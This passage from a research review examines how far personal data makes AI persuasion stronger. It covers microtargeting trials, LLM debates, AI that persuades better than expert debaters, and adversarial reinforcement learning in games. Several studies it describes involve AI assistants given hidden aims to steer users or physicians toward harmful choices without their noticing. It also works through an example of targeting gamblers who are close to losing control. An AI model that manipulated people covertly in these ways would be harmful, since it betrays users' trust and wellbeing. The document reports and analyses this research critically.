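Targeting ads by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. This gain comes from tailoring and is large in relative terms, but its absolute size depends on how well the best ad works. If that ad has a 1-point effect, a 70% gain adds 0.7 points. The advantage differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

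The formula can help explain why matching on more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. If four characteristics each predict the response with ρ = 0.1 and don't overlap, together they reach ρ = 0.2 and the gain doubles. If they all reflect the same underlying difference, ρ stays at 0.1. Party, ideology and moral values overlap a good deal in the United States. Another possible reason is that each added characteristic left the model fewer people of each type to learn from.

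One experiment points to much larger gains. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, showed people one of five real ads against Joe Biden a few days before the 2020 election. The first 1,416 respondents saw a random ad. A model then used their answers and traits such as age, race, party and ideology to choose ads for the next 845. Among 586 unaligned people who had not yet voted, intention to vote for Biden was 7.1 points lower with targeted ads than with random ones. Almost all of the difference came from matching ads to people, rather than from showing everyone the same strong ad.

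By the formula, a gain of 7.1 points with five ads requires a ρσ of about 6 points, three times the standard deviation that Coppock and colleagues found. Unaligned voters in the last week of a campaign may differ that much. The result is a reason to run a larger trial, but it is a poor basis for estimating ρσ because it comes from one of three party groups, there was no significant effect overall, and under a different statistical model it was no longer significant at the usual level. The two groups being compared also took the survey at different times instead of being randomly assigned.

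### Predicting which messages help a smoker

Ad experiments estimate how groups respond, but Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the reactions of individuals in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*. They used data from 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or planned to. Each smoker had rated ten messages, drawn at random from a pool of 124, on five-point scales for content quality and for how much the messages would help with cravings and with quitting.

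The researchers gave language models a profile of each smoker and seven of that person's ratings, and asked them to predict the other three. They tried GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-4-Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best of these digital twins got 49% of ratings exactly right for content, 45% for cravings and 49% for quitting. Models that had not seen the smoker's own ratings never exceeded 39%.

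This improvement may have little to do with the messages. Some people call nearly everything "very good". A twin given seven such ratings will probably predict the eighth correctly, but that prediction won't help choose which message to send. None of the comparison methods simply repeated each smoker's usual rating, so the study can't distinguish predicting someone's rating habits from predicting what helps them. The twins were also about as accurate with one earlier rating as with seven, which fits the idea that they mostly learned each smoker's usual level of rating.

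Most ratings were favourable, so a model could look accurate on a coarse measure just by predicting favourable ones. When the researchers merged the five ratings into positive, neutral and negative, the best twin was right about content 75% of the time. GPT-4o-mini reached 69% without any of the smoker's ratings, even though its exact predictions agreed with people's answers barely more than expected by chance.

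Smokers rated messages chosen using the twins' scores more highly than randomly chosen ones, so the scores could help a health service find good generic messages. To show that the twins can tailor messages to individuals, researchers would need to test whether the twins can predict which of two messages the same person prefers. They would then need to test whether the preferred message helps that person quit, because Han and colleagues recorded opinions of messages and acknowledge that these may not fully capture the effect on behaviour.

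### A few very vulnerable people

The bell curve in the formula describes some kinds of persuasion poorly. Suppose 2% of a betting site's customers are close to losing control of their gambling, and a late-night offer raises their chance of placing a bet by 20 percentage points but has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.4 points. The standard deviation is 2.8 points, almost the same as in the meal-kit example, where people differed mildly and nobody came to much harm.

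Suppose the site has a model that detects 80% of the vulnerable customers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the others (its specificity). Among 1,000 customers, 20 are vulnerable, and the model flags 16 of them. It also wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 flagged customers, or 14%, are vulnerable, but that is seven times the 2% base rate. By sending the offer to about 11% of its customers, the site reaches 80% of those it can exploit. Sending it to the 98 customers flagged by mistake costs the site almost nothing. Those mistakes would matter more if the site used the model to protect people, for example by blocking the accounts of everyone it flagged.

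Such harm is hard to detect with an ordinary trial. If 10% of customers would have placed a bet anyway, a trial would need about 90,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. A trial of only flagged customers, for whom the average effect is 2.8 percentage points, would need about 2,000 in each group. But the testers would have to screen roughly 35,000 customers to find enough flagged ones, and they would need to know beforehand which weakness to look for.

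## Experiments comparing tailored and generic persuasion

Many studies of tailored AI persuasion can't show whether tailored messages persuade better than generic ones, because no participant gets a generic message. They compare a message tailored to its reader with one written for somebody else, or an AI that has personal data with a human who has none. In trials that included a generic message, the effect of tailoring has ranged from a clear loss of persuasiveness to a large gain.

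### Matched and mismatched ads

Matz and colleagues ran four studies with 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as extraverts and introverts. The 120 participants marked which ad in each pair they found more effective, then took a personality test. The higher people scored on extraversion, openness or conscientiousness, the more they favoured the ad written for people high in that trait. For example, when someone was one standard deviation more extraverted than average, their preference for the extraverts' ad was 0.40 standard deviations stronger than average. Agreeableness made no clear difference. When the researchers repeated the study with 471 people, the same three traits had smaller effects, between 0.16 and 0.29 standard deviations.

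The second study covered more topics, with mixed results. Matching sneaker ads to personality worked for openness and extraversion but not for conscientiousness or agreeableness. Matching messages about exercise to whether people mainly pursue successes or avoid setbacks showed no clear effect. Appeals for climate action did better when they matched a reader's concern for loyalty, fairness or authority, but not when they matched a concern for care or purity.

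In the third study, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted would pay $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted ad, after the researchers adjusted for what these people would pay for the phone in the other ads. In the strictest version, each of 320 people saw only one iPhone ad and one climate speech. Matching still raised the ratings but had no detectable effect on what people said they would pay or donate.

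None of these comparisons includes a generic ad. If the nurse prefers a meal-kit ad written for parents to one written for students, the parents' ad still might not sell more kits than a generic one.

Only the fourth study, with 297 people, had a generic group. The researchers already knew these participants' personality scores, so they had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) write each person an ad based on their most unusual trait. They compared these with generic ads for the same products, a weekend in Rome and Nike sneakers. They present the result as further evidence for tailoring. But the generic sneaker ads came from the prompt "Write a short ad for a Nike Sneaker", and each person saw one of five, chosen at random. The study therefore measured the advantage of tailored ads over an ordinary generic ad, which may be larger than their advantage over the best one.

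Other work on personality has the same gap. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 1,244 people gave higher ratings to real political ads from Facebook when the ad's openness score was close to their own. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write one-line ads for an invented phone and tested them, alongside ads by humans, on 400 people. Readers high in openness who saw GPT-3.5's ad for open people rated their likelihood of buying the phone at 4.14 on a five-point scale, on average, compared with 3.69 for other readers of that ad. For the ad aimed at neurotic people, the intended readers averaged 3.77 and everyone else 4.15, a difference that could be due to chance. Because these comparisons are between different readers of the same ad, the result for openness might mean only that open people like new phones.

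Tailoring can also change the substance of a message by accident. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) asked GPT-4 to write smartwatch and flu vaccine messages for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. In their first study, with 189 people in China, matching worked for only one of the four combinations of trait and topic. The smartwatch message for open people called the watch "a timepiece of art", while the one for less open people listed health data, calls and payments. Once the researchers specified which features every message had to mention, matching worked for several traits and topics.

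Xu and colleagues also found that people generally preferred an outgoing tone in ads for music festivals and a kind one in ads for donations, whatever their own personality. An advertiser who knew this could write one good generic ad and would have less to gain from personality data.

### What the 81% in the GPT-4 debates compares

In a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, each participant spent about ten minutes arguing an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents of each kind had six facts about the participant. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

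People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than people who debated a human who had none. Because the comparison varies both who the debater was and whether the debater had the facts, it can't show how much of the advantage came from tailoring.

Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than those of humans without data, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher, so there may have been no difference. With personal data, GPT-4's odds were 81.2% higher than those of the same human group. Personal data therefore raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49).

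Even this smaller gain is uncertain. The original article reported it as statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected in September 2026 (*Author Correction*). The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds, with a confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07). Salvi and colleagues now say they cannot conclusively establish from this comparison that personal data gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

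The study's other headline figure is that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human without it 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is the odds ratio converted to a probability (1.812 divided by 2.812). By the same conversion, tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive than generic GPT-4 about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%.

The result is uncertain mostly because the trial was small, with 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups. If the true gain is as large as the estimate, the trial would have needed about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The corrected result is still weak evidence for tailoring, and a larger trial of the same design would be worth running.

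The experiment also had no group that skipped the debate, so it is hard to say how far any debater moved people in absolute terms. In every group except the one facing tailored GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Some of the 81% may therefore reflect participants persuading themselves of their assigned position when they faced a human.

### In politics, the generic message is hard to beat

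In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts included all the groups needed to measure how much tailoring adds to persuasion. First, 8,587 American participants reported ten facts about themselves, including age, job, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. Some people got a generic message, others got one based on up to nine of their own attributes, and a third group got one based on attributes that weren't theirs. A control group read nothing. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

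| Issue | Generic message | Tailored message | Message tailored to the wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, tailoring made messages 1.4 points less persuasive. That difference could be due to chance, and the results are also compatible with a gain of a little under a point. But tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than generic ones on China and NATO.

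The NATO results show that comparing tailored messages only with mismatched ones can be misleading. Correctly tailored messages did 4.7 points better than mismatched ones but 2.8 points worse than the generic message.

Putting more attributes in the prompt didn't clearly help either. Each extra one added an estimated 0.13 points, though the true effect could easily be zero, and no single attribute was significantly better than the others.

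Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons for the result. The best case for a policy may not depend on the audience. GPT-4 may have been inaccurate about what narrow groups of Americans believe, or it may have put readers off by stereotyping each group. A better model could overcome the last two problems, but not the first.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reported two further studies on controversial American issues. In these too, tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and neither were messages that engaged people in an exchange.

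Hackenburg and colleagues then tested conversations on a much larger scale, in the study that *Science* published in December 2025. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political positions with 19 models. Before and after the conversation, people rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

- **Prompting.** The model's instructions included the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it.
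- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on past conversations together with those ratings and explanations and nine demographic and political facts.
- **A reward model.** This is the researchers' system for picking the reply likely to persuade most. Here it also used all of these personal data.

In the pooled results from all methods and experiments, tailoring added 0.43 points to the 8.5-point effect of generic persuasion, an improvement of about 5%. The 95% confidence interval was 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is probably real. All three methods gave similar gains, none above 1 point. If people differ little in which arguments persuade them, we would expect a gain this small.

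The table sets this beside the other changes that the researchers tested.

| Change | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring, all three methods | The same approach without personal data | 0.4 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | Telling it only to be as persuasive as it can | 2.3 |
| Reward model trained for persuasion, open models | The same models without it | 2.3 |
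| Reward model trained for persuasion, leading commercial models | The same models without it | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | The same models without it | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | Estimated from a trend across models | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 | GPT-4o as of August 2024 | 3.5 |

Most of these changes increased persuasion clearly more than tailoring did, but persuasion training had only a small advantage over tailoring in the leading commercial models. A reward model added 0.6 points to them, which is within the range of uncertainty for tailoring. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, which shows that a developer's ordinary training can matter far more than either tailoring or persuasion training.

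The number of checkable claims in a conversation seems to explain much of the variation in persuasion. It accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, the whole gain from tailoring was equivalent to between one and two extra claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions.

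This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or write more. Still, the result contrasts with the one for moral reframing, where models told to use that strategy were less persuasive than models told simply to persuade.

The 0.43 points also don't include the effect of anything the chatbots learned during the conversations, which averaged seven turns. Someone who opposes a policy because of its cost will probably say so by the second message, and even a generic chatbot can then address that objection.

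### Donations, stocks and a flood barrier

Most of these political trials measured opinions that participants could change without giving anything up. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave Americans a ten-cent bonus to keep or to share among six cancer charities. Each participant saw six short social media posts, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by humans. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to a very different person.

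In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and posts tailored to a different sort of person raised less. In the second, with 642 people, the average tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus and the average generic post 11.1%, a difference of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a cent.

The gain in the second study combines AI and human posts. The study reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first study but had new human writers, who this time competed for a prize and wrote tailored posts for people who shared their demographic profile. The new writers may have contributed to the gain, although the benefit of tailoring didn't differ significantly between AI and human posts. All six posts also drew on the same ten cents, so a tailored post could receive money that would otherwise have gone to the others, without making anyone more generous.

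The harm from false tailoring matters because real profiles contain mistakes. Suppose that correct tailoring adds 1 point to a message's effect and wrong tailoring reduces it by 3, roughly the average loss in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts. A persuader must then be right more than 75% of the time to beat the generic message. With the filtered ChatGPT histories, Llama's accuracy was barely above that threshold for gender and well below it for age. However, most real errors would be milder than those in the donation trial, where an older, religious, conservative man could get a post tailored to a young, secular, left-wing woman.

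The largest tailoring gain comes from a trial of investment advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three real but anonymized drug companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. Every version of the AI had the person's first ranking and the reasons for it, drew on the same evidence and followed the same six stages of argument. Half of the participants got a version that was also given their values and their circumstances, such as age group, job, income and household. It had to connect every reply to a fact about their life.

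Of the people who got this version, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking, by an average of 1.48 compared with 0.98 for the others, on a scale where 4 is the greatest possible distance between two rankings. Adapting the AI's tone to a person's personality had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

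A gain of 24 percentage points is very large for this field, but the researchers had chosen companies that were about equally attractive, so many people may have had little reason to defend their first ranking. Tailoring also had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company, or on their confidence.

The AI's use of personal facts is also troubling. The researchers had assigned its ranking in advance, without regard to the participant, so personal facts changed only how the AI argued for that ranking. An honest adviser who learns that a client is about to retire might recommend something else.

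Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, used the same model and got the opposite result. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It explained its arguments to half of the participants through their job, studies or hobbies. Half also got a warm version with praise and emojis.

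The plain, impersonal assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made this reduction about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, and so did warmth alone. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. People's decisions didn't differ detectably between groups. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

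The two trials used personal facts differently. An investor's income and age affect how much risk they should take, so mentioning them can strengthen an argument, but an analogy with gardening gives a gardener no information about a flood budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the references to people's backgrounds, which made answers about 21 words longer, may have diluted the arguments. They also consider whether obvious tailoring made people suspicious, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the investment adviser also mentioned personal facts openly.

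### Why the results differ

The two camps disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. In the strictest study by Matz and colleagues, tailoring improved ratings but didn't change how much people would pay. In the investment trial, tailoring changed people's rankings but didn't make them think the AI was more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. Ratings can therefore either exaggerate the effect of tailoring or miss it.

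The strength of the generic message matters at least as much. If the model is asked only for "a short ad", the result is easy to improve on. Hackenburg and Margetts set a harder test by telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion and choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect. Without a generic group, researchers can credit tailoring with an effect that a good argument would have had anyway. Yazan and colleagues describe an example from political experiments by Lin and colleagues. Every chatbot in the first three experiments tailored its answers, and an analysis ranked tailoring as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added an untailored group and found no significant difference between tailored and untailored answers.

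Supporters of tailoring can fairly object that nearly all the trials used too little data. Six or nine facts from a questionnaire are a poor substitute for months of someone's conversations. But the results so far haven't closely matched the amount of data. Going from one attribute to nine did little in the GPT-4 experiment, and people's written reasons for their views added less than a point in the *Science* study. The investment adviser gained a great deal from a similar profile.

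The investment trial only partly supports Teeny and Matz's argument that psychological traits are a better basis for tailoring than demographics. Tailoring to people's circumstances and values worked, but adapting the AI's tone to their personality had no reliable effect. The successful version combined demographic facts with values, so the trial can't show which mattered. The trial also used personality only to change the AI's tone, whereas Matz used it to change how the ads described the product.

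Differences in topic may best explain why the newest trials got different results. Personal facts probably help persuasion most when they bear directly on the choice. A person's income and plans are good reasons to prefer one investment to another, but they have less to do with whether their country should support NATO. If this is right, political experiments understate what tailoring can do in shopping, health and personal finance, where people already ask chatbots for advice. According to Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT began letting users connect their financial accounts in June 2026. However, the evidence for this explanation comes largely from one trial with 240 people, and the trials differ in many ways besides topic.

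### A trial that could settle the dispute

The people who expect large gains from tailoring and the people who expect small ones could agree on a test in advance. Volunteers would donate several months of real chats, searches and purchases, as participants in the study by Zaman and Garimella donated their ChatGPT histories. Researchers would then randomly assign each volunteer to one of five groups:

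1. a control group that discusses an unrelated subject with the AI
2. a group that talks to a strong generic persuader, built on a current model, with the best instructions and training that earlier tests have found
3. a group that talks to the same persuader with a short demographic profile
4. a group that talks to the same persuader with the volunteer's full history
5. a group that talks to the same persuader with a stranger's history.

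The tailoring gain is the difference between the second and fourth groups. The third group would show whether rich data work better than thin data. The fifth would show whether the content of the history matters, since even somebody else's long record might change how a model writes. The researchers should also record people's views after the AI's first message, before the generic persuader has learned much about them.

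Experiments should cover both political questions and decisions that depend on personal circumstances, such as choosing a savings account or a phone plan. For these decisions, researchers should measure what people do with their own money, then check again some weeks later. They should randomly assign the outcome the AI tries to steer people toward, as in the investment trial, to distinguish steering from good advice.

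Such a trial would have to be large to detect a small gain from tailoring. Suppose people's final answers on a 100-point scale vary by about 20 points around what their earlier answers would predict. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain would then require about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting the 0.43-point gain in the *Science* study would require about 34,000. Fewer than 100 people in each group would be enough to detect a gain as large as the one in the investment trial, so a small pilot could quickly test whether that result holds with richer data.

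None of the trials described here came close to this design. They gave the AI at most a set of questionnaire answers and a few written explanations, and the most demanding comparisons with generic messages used models from 2025 or earlier. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the histories and the model, so it could run most of this trial without recruiting anyone or publishing the result.

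## Strong influence without personal data

AI can be a strong persuader even when tailoring its messages to individuals adds little. In the *Science* study, personal data added less than half a point to the 8.5 points that chatbots achieved without it. In several trials reported in 2026, AI systems competed with skilled human persuaders or advised professionals, mostly without a profile of the person they were influencing.

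### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

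The AI was one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All six had instructions to persuade by providing information, and the researchers don't describe giving any of them a profile of the listener.

The human experts were 56 debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the ten topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows persuasive effects in points relative to the control group.

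| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI therefore moved people by about 13 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The AI's lead was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners the researchers examined, so it didn't depend on one receptive kind of person.

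In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

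A convincing AI doesn't always change what people do with their money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants found the chatbots more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups. Unlike a fundraiser, though, an adviser may encourage one person to donate and another to keep the money, and the effects of such advice can cancel out in an average.

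### Why limiting the AI removed its lead

The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this difference mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tried improving the debaters' performance and restraining the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters had about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts but were not significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

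The researchers also made some of the AIs write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. These AIs' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

This suggests that the AI's lead came from how much it could say in the time available, rather than from unusual insight into the listener. Both the slower and the faster AI could read people's replies, and their conversations lasted almost the same number of turns.

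The extra words apparently mattered because they contained more factual claims, accurate or not. The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and listeners' ratings fell most for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor. Listeners were also bad at spotting falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

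The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The experiment changed speed and length together and didn't randomise the number of claims separately. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a total of only four or five. The slower AI made more than twice as many and still only matched them.

It's also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little support, or a long list might make a case look strong. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that with more claims, listeners are more likely to come across the argument that suits them best.

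That last possibility would make prediction partly unnecessary. In the example with five equally good meal-kit ads, using perfect predictions to choose each customer's ad gained 3.5 points. A chatbot could instead give the nurse all five arguments and let her respond to her favourite. If the other four did no harm, it would get the full 3.5 points without predicting anything. A profile would then add little, even if people differed a good deal in what persuades them.

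### Experts who followed a coin flip

People who use AI agents for expert work usually assume that the expert still makes the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 specialists in causal analysis. The specialists used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about methods and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

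Each decision had two defensible options. For example, analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, adds that the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

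On the four decisions about methods, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have done so half the time by chance, so the effect of the coin flip is a better measure. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%). The agent also led many of them to abandon a position they had already taken.

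The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the earlier choices affected the results on which the analysts based their advice. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% figure is rough because the study had only 50 people. Steering usually relies on prediction, but here it made prediction possible. Someone who knew the agent's preferences and nothing about the analysts could predict much of their advice.

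When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The trial's results don't show whether analysts were convinced or just went along. Going along is easy when both options are reasonable and no real farmer will suffer. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Neither point accounts for a 72-point effect of a coin flip, but analysts might resist more if they had strong views or their own money at stake.

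A writing tool can have a similar influence without making an argument. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people, whose views on subjects such as the death penalty moved towards the bias in the tool's suggestions. Warning them about the bias didn't prevent this.

### Assistants with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied assistants that steered people towards bad choices. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good solution and three worse ones. Participants rated all four, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the solutions again.

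All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to help the user. Another had a hidden scoring system that awarded 100 points for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and none for the good one. A third had the same scoring system and a list of established manipulation tactics.

The study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the assistants with hidden aims increased preference for the bad options by up to 38 percentage points in financial problems and 20 in emotional ones. The list of tactics didn't reliably increase the effect. Most users still found these assistants helpful, though some mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked.

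All three assistants in this trial had the user's scores from a ten-question personality test, so it is not another case of influence without personal data. Sabour and colleagues also instructed the two assistants with hidden aims to consider the weaknesses associated with those traits. Because the helpful assistant had the scores too, the trial shows the effect of the hidden aim but not how much the scores contributed to it. Measuring that contribution would have required another assistant with the same aim and no scores.

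The scores may not have been very useful. Ten questions give only a rough measure of personality, and participants were playing a character whose needs and budget the researchers had written. The assistants could read those needs directly.

An AI with a hidden aim also swayed doctors with long experience in their field. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians make decisions about anonymised neurocritical care cases with the help of an AI. Every physician used the same model under two sets of instructions. Their decisions were harmful 2% of the time when it steered them towards the correct options, and 49% of the time when it steered them towards harmful ones. Experts had chosen the options for each case, so the target didn't depend on anything about the doctor. Only two of the 225 reported suspecting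 systematic steering.

### Conversations that tailor themselves

Someone who thinks tailoring matters can reply that even an AI with no profile learns about people from what they tell it. For example, a coin flip decided which option the coding agent favoured, but the agent could still respond to the doubts an analyst expressed.

In the experiment with the slower AI, restricting speed and message length reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, from roughly 14, even though it could still read every reply. Reading replies therefore wasn't enough to produce the full effect. But short messages also leave less room to use what a person has said, and adaptation might account for much or very little of the remaining 10 or so points.

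Human persuaders can adapt too, but it didn't seem to help them much. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, but the persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have turned to stories and questions with the people who were hardest to convince. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from engaging people in an exchange.

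Researchers could measure the benefit of adaptation by comparing two AIs whose messages match in length, speed and number of claims. One would respond freely. The other would present a prepared case and answer direct questions, without using anything people revealed about themselves. If both persuaded equally well, the volume of information would explain most of the effect. If the adaptive AI did much better, studies that compare a profile with no profile would be missing most of the tailoring.

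### What predictive accuracy would miss

A test that measured only how accurately a model predicts users' traits and choices would miss some of the danger. The model in the physicians' trial would get the same score under both sets of instructions, although one set led to about 25 times as many harmful decisions as the other. The helpful and harmful assistants in the trial by Sabour and colleagues would also score the same, because they used the same model and personality data. An agent can even push an option chosen by coin flip, which requires no predictions about the user.

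Predictive accuracy still matters for some risks, such as a model finding the few gamblers who are close to losing control. But to detect the kinds of influence in these trials, a developer would have to measure how far people's beliefs and behaviour move towards a target, as Akbulut and colleagues did.

A chatbot that uses someone's replies to choose its next argument may, in a sense, be predicting what will work on that person at that moment. A test of how well a model guesses people's age, personality or vote from their old chats wouldn't measure that skill.

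## Systems that learn from a person's reactions

A system can learn what works on people through trial and error. It acts, records how the person reacts, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought the reaction its designers reward, a process called reinforcement learning. This requires no questionnaire or theory of personality, but it takes more attempts than anyone would sit through. One solution is to let the system practise on a model of people first.

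### Steering players in three games

In 2020, Dezfouli and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate human players in each of three simple games. After every move, the network updated a summary of the game so far and assigned a probability to each possible next move. The researchers then trained a second system, the adversary, against this network. The adversary controlled what the network saw or won, and was rewarded whenever the network did what the researchers wanted. Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on real people. In two of the three games, the network kept running in the background, summarising each person's play so that the adversary could respond to it.

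In the first game, people chose between two squares 100 times and won a cent whenever they found a reward. The adversary had to steer them towards one of the squares. Rewarding only that square would have made this trivial, so the rules required exactly 25 rewards on each:

maximise E[number of choices of the target square], with 25 rewards on each square

The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, when equal rewards might be expected to produce an even split. The adversary achieved this by tending to reward the target when the person was likely to pick it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to pick that one. In simulations, it also exploited players who would try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back, by putting a reward there just after they had left.

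The second game tested attention. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of mistakes over 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing the order of the symbols but not the number of each.

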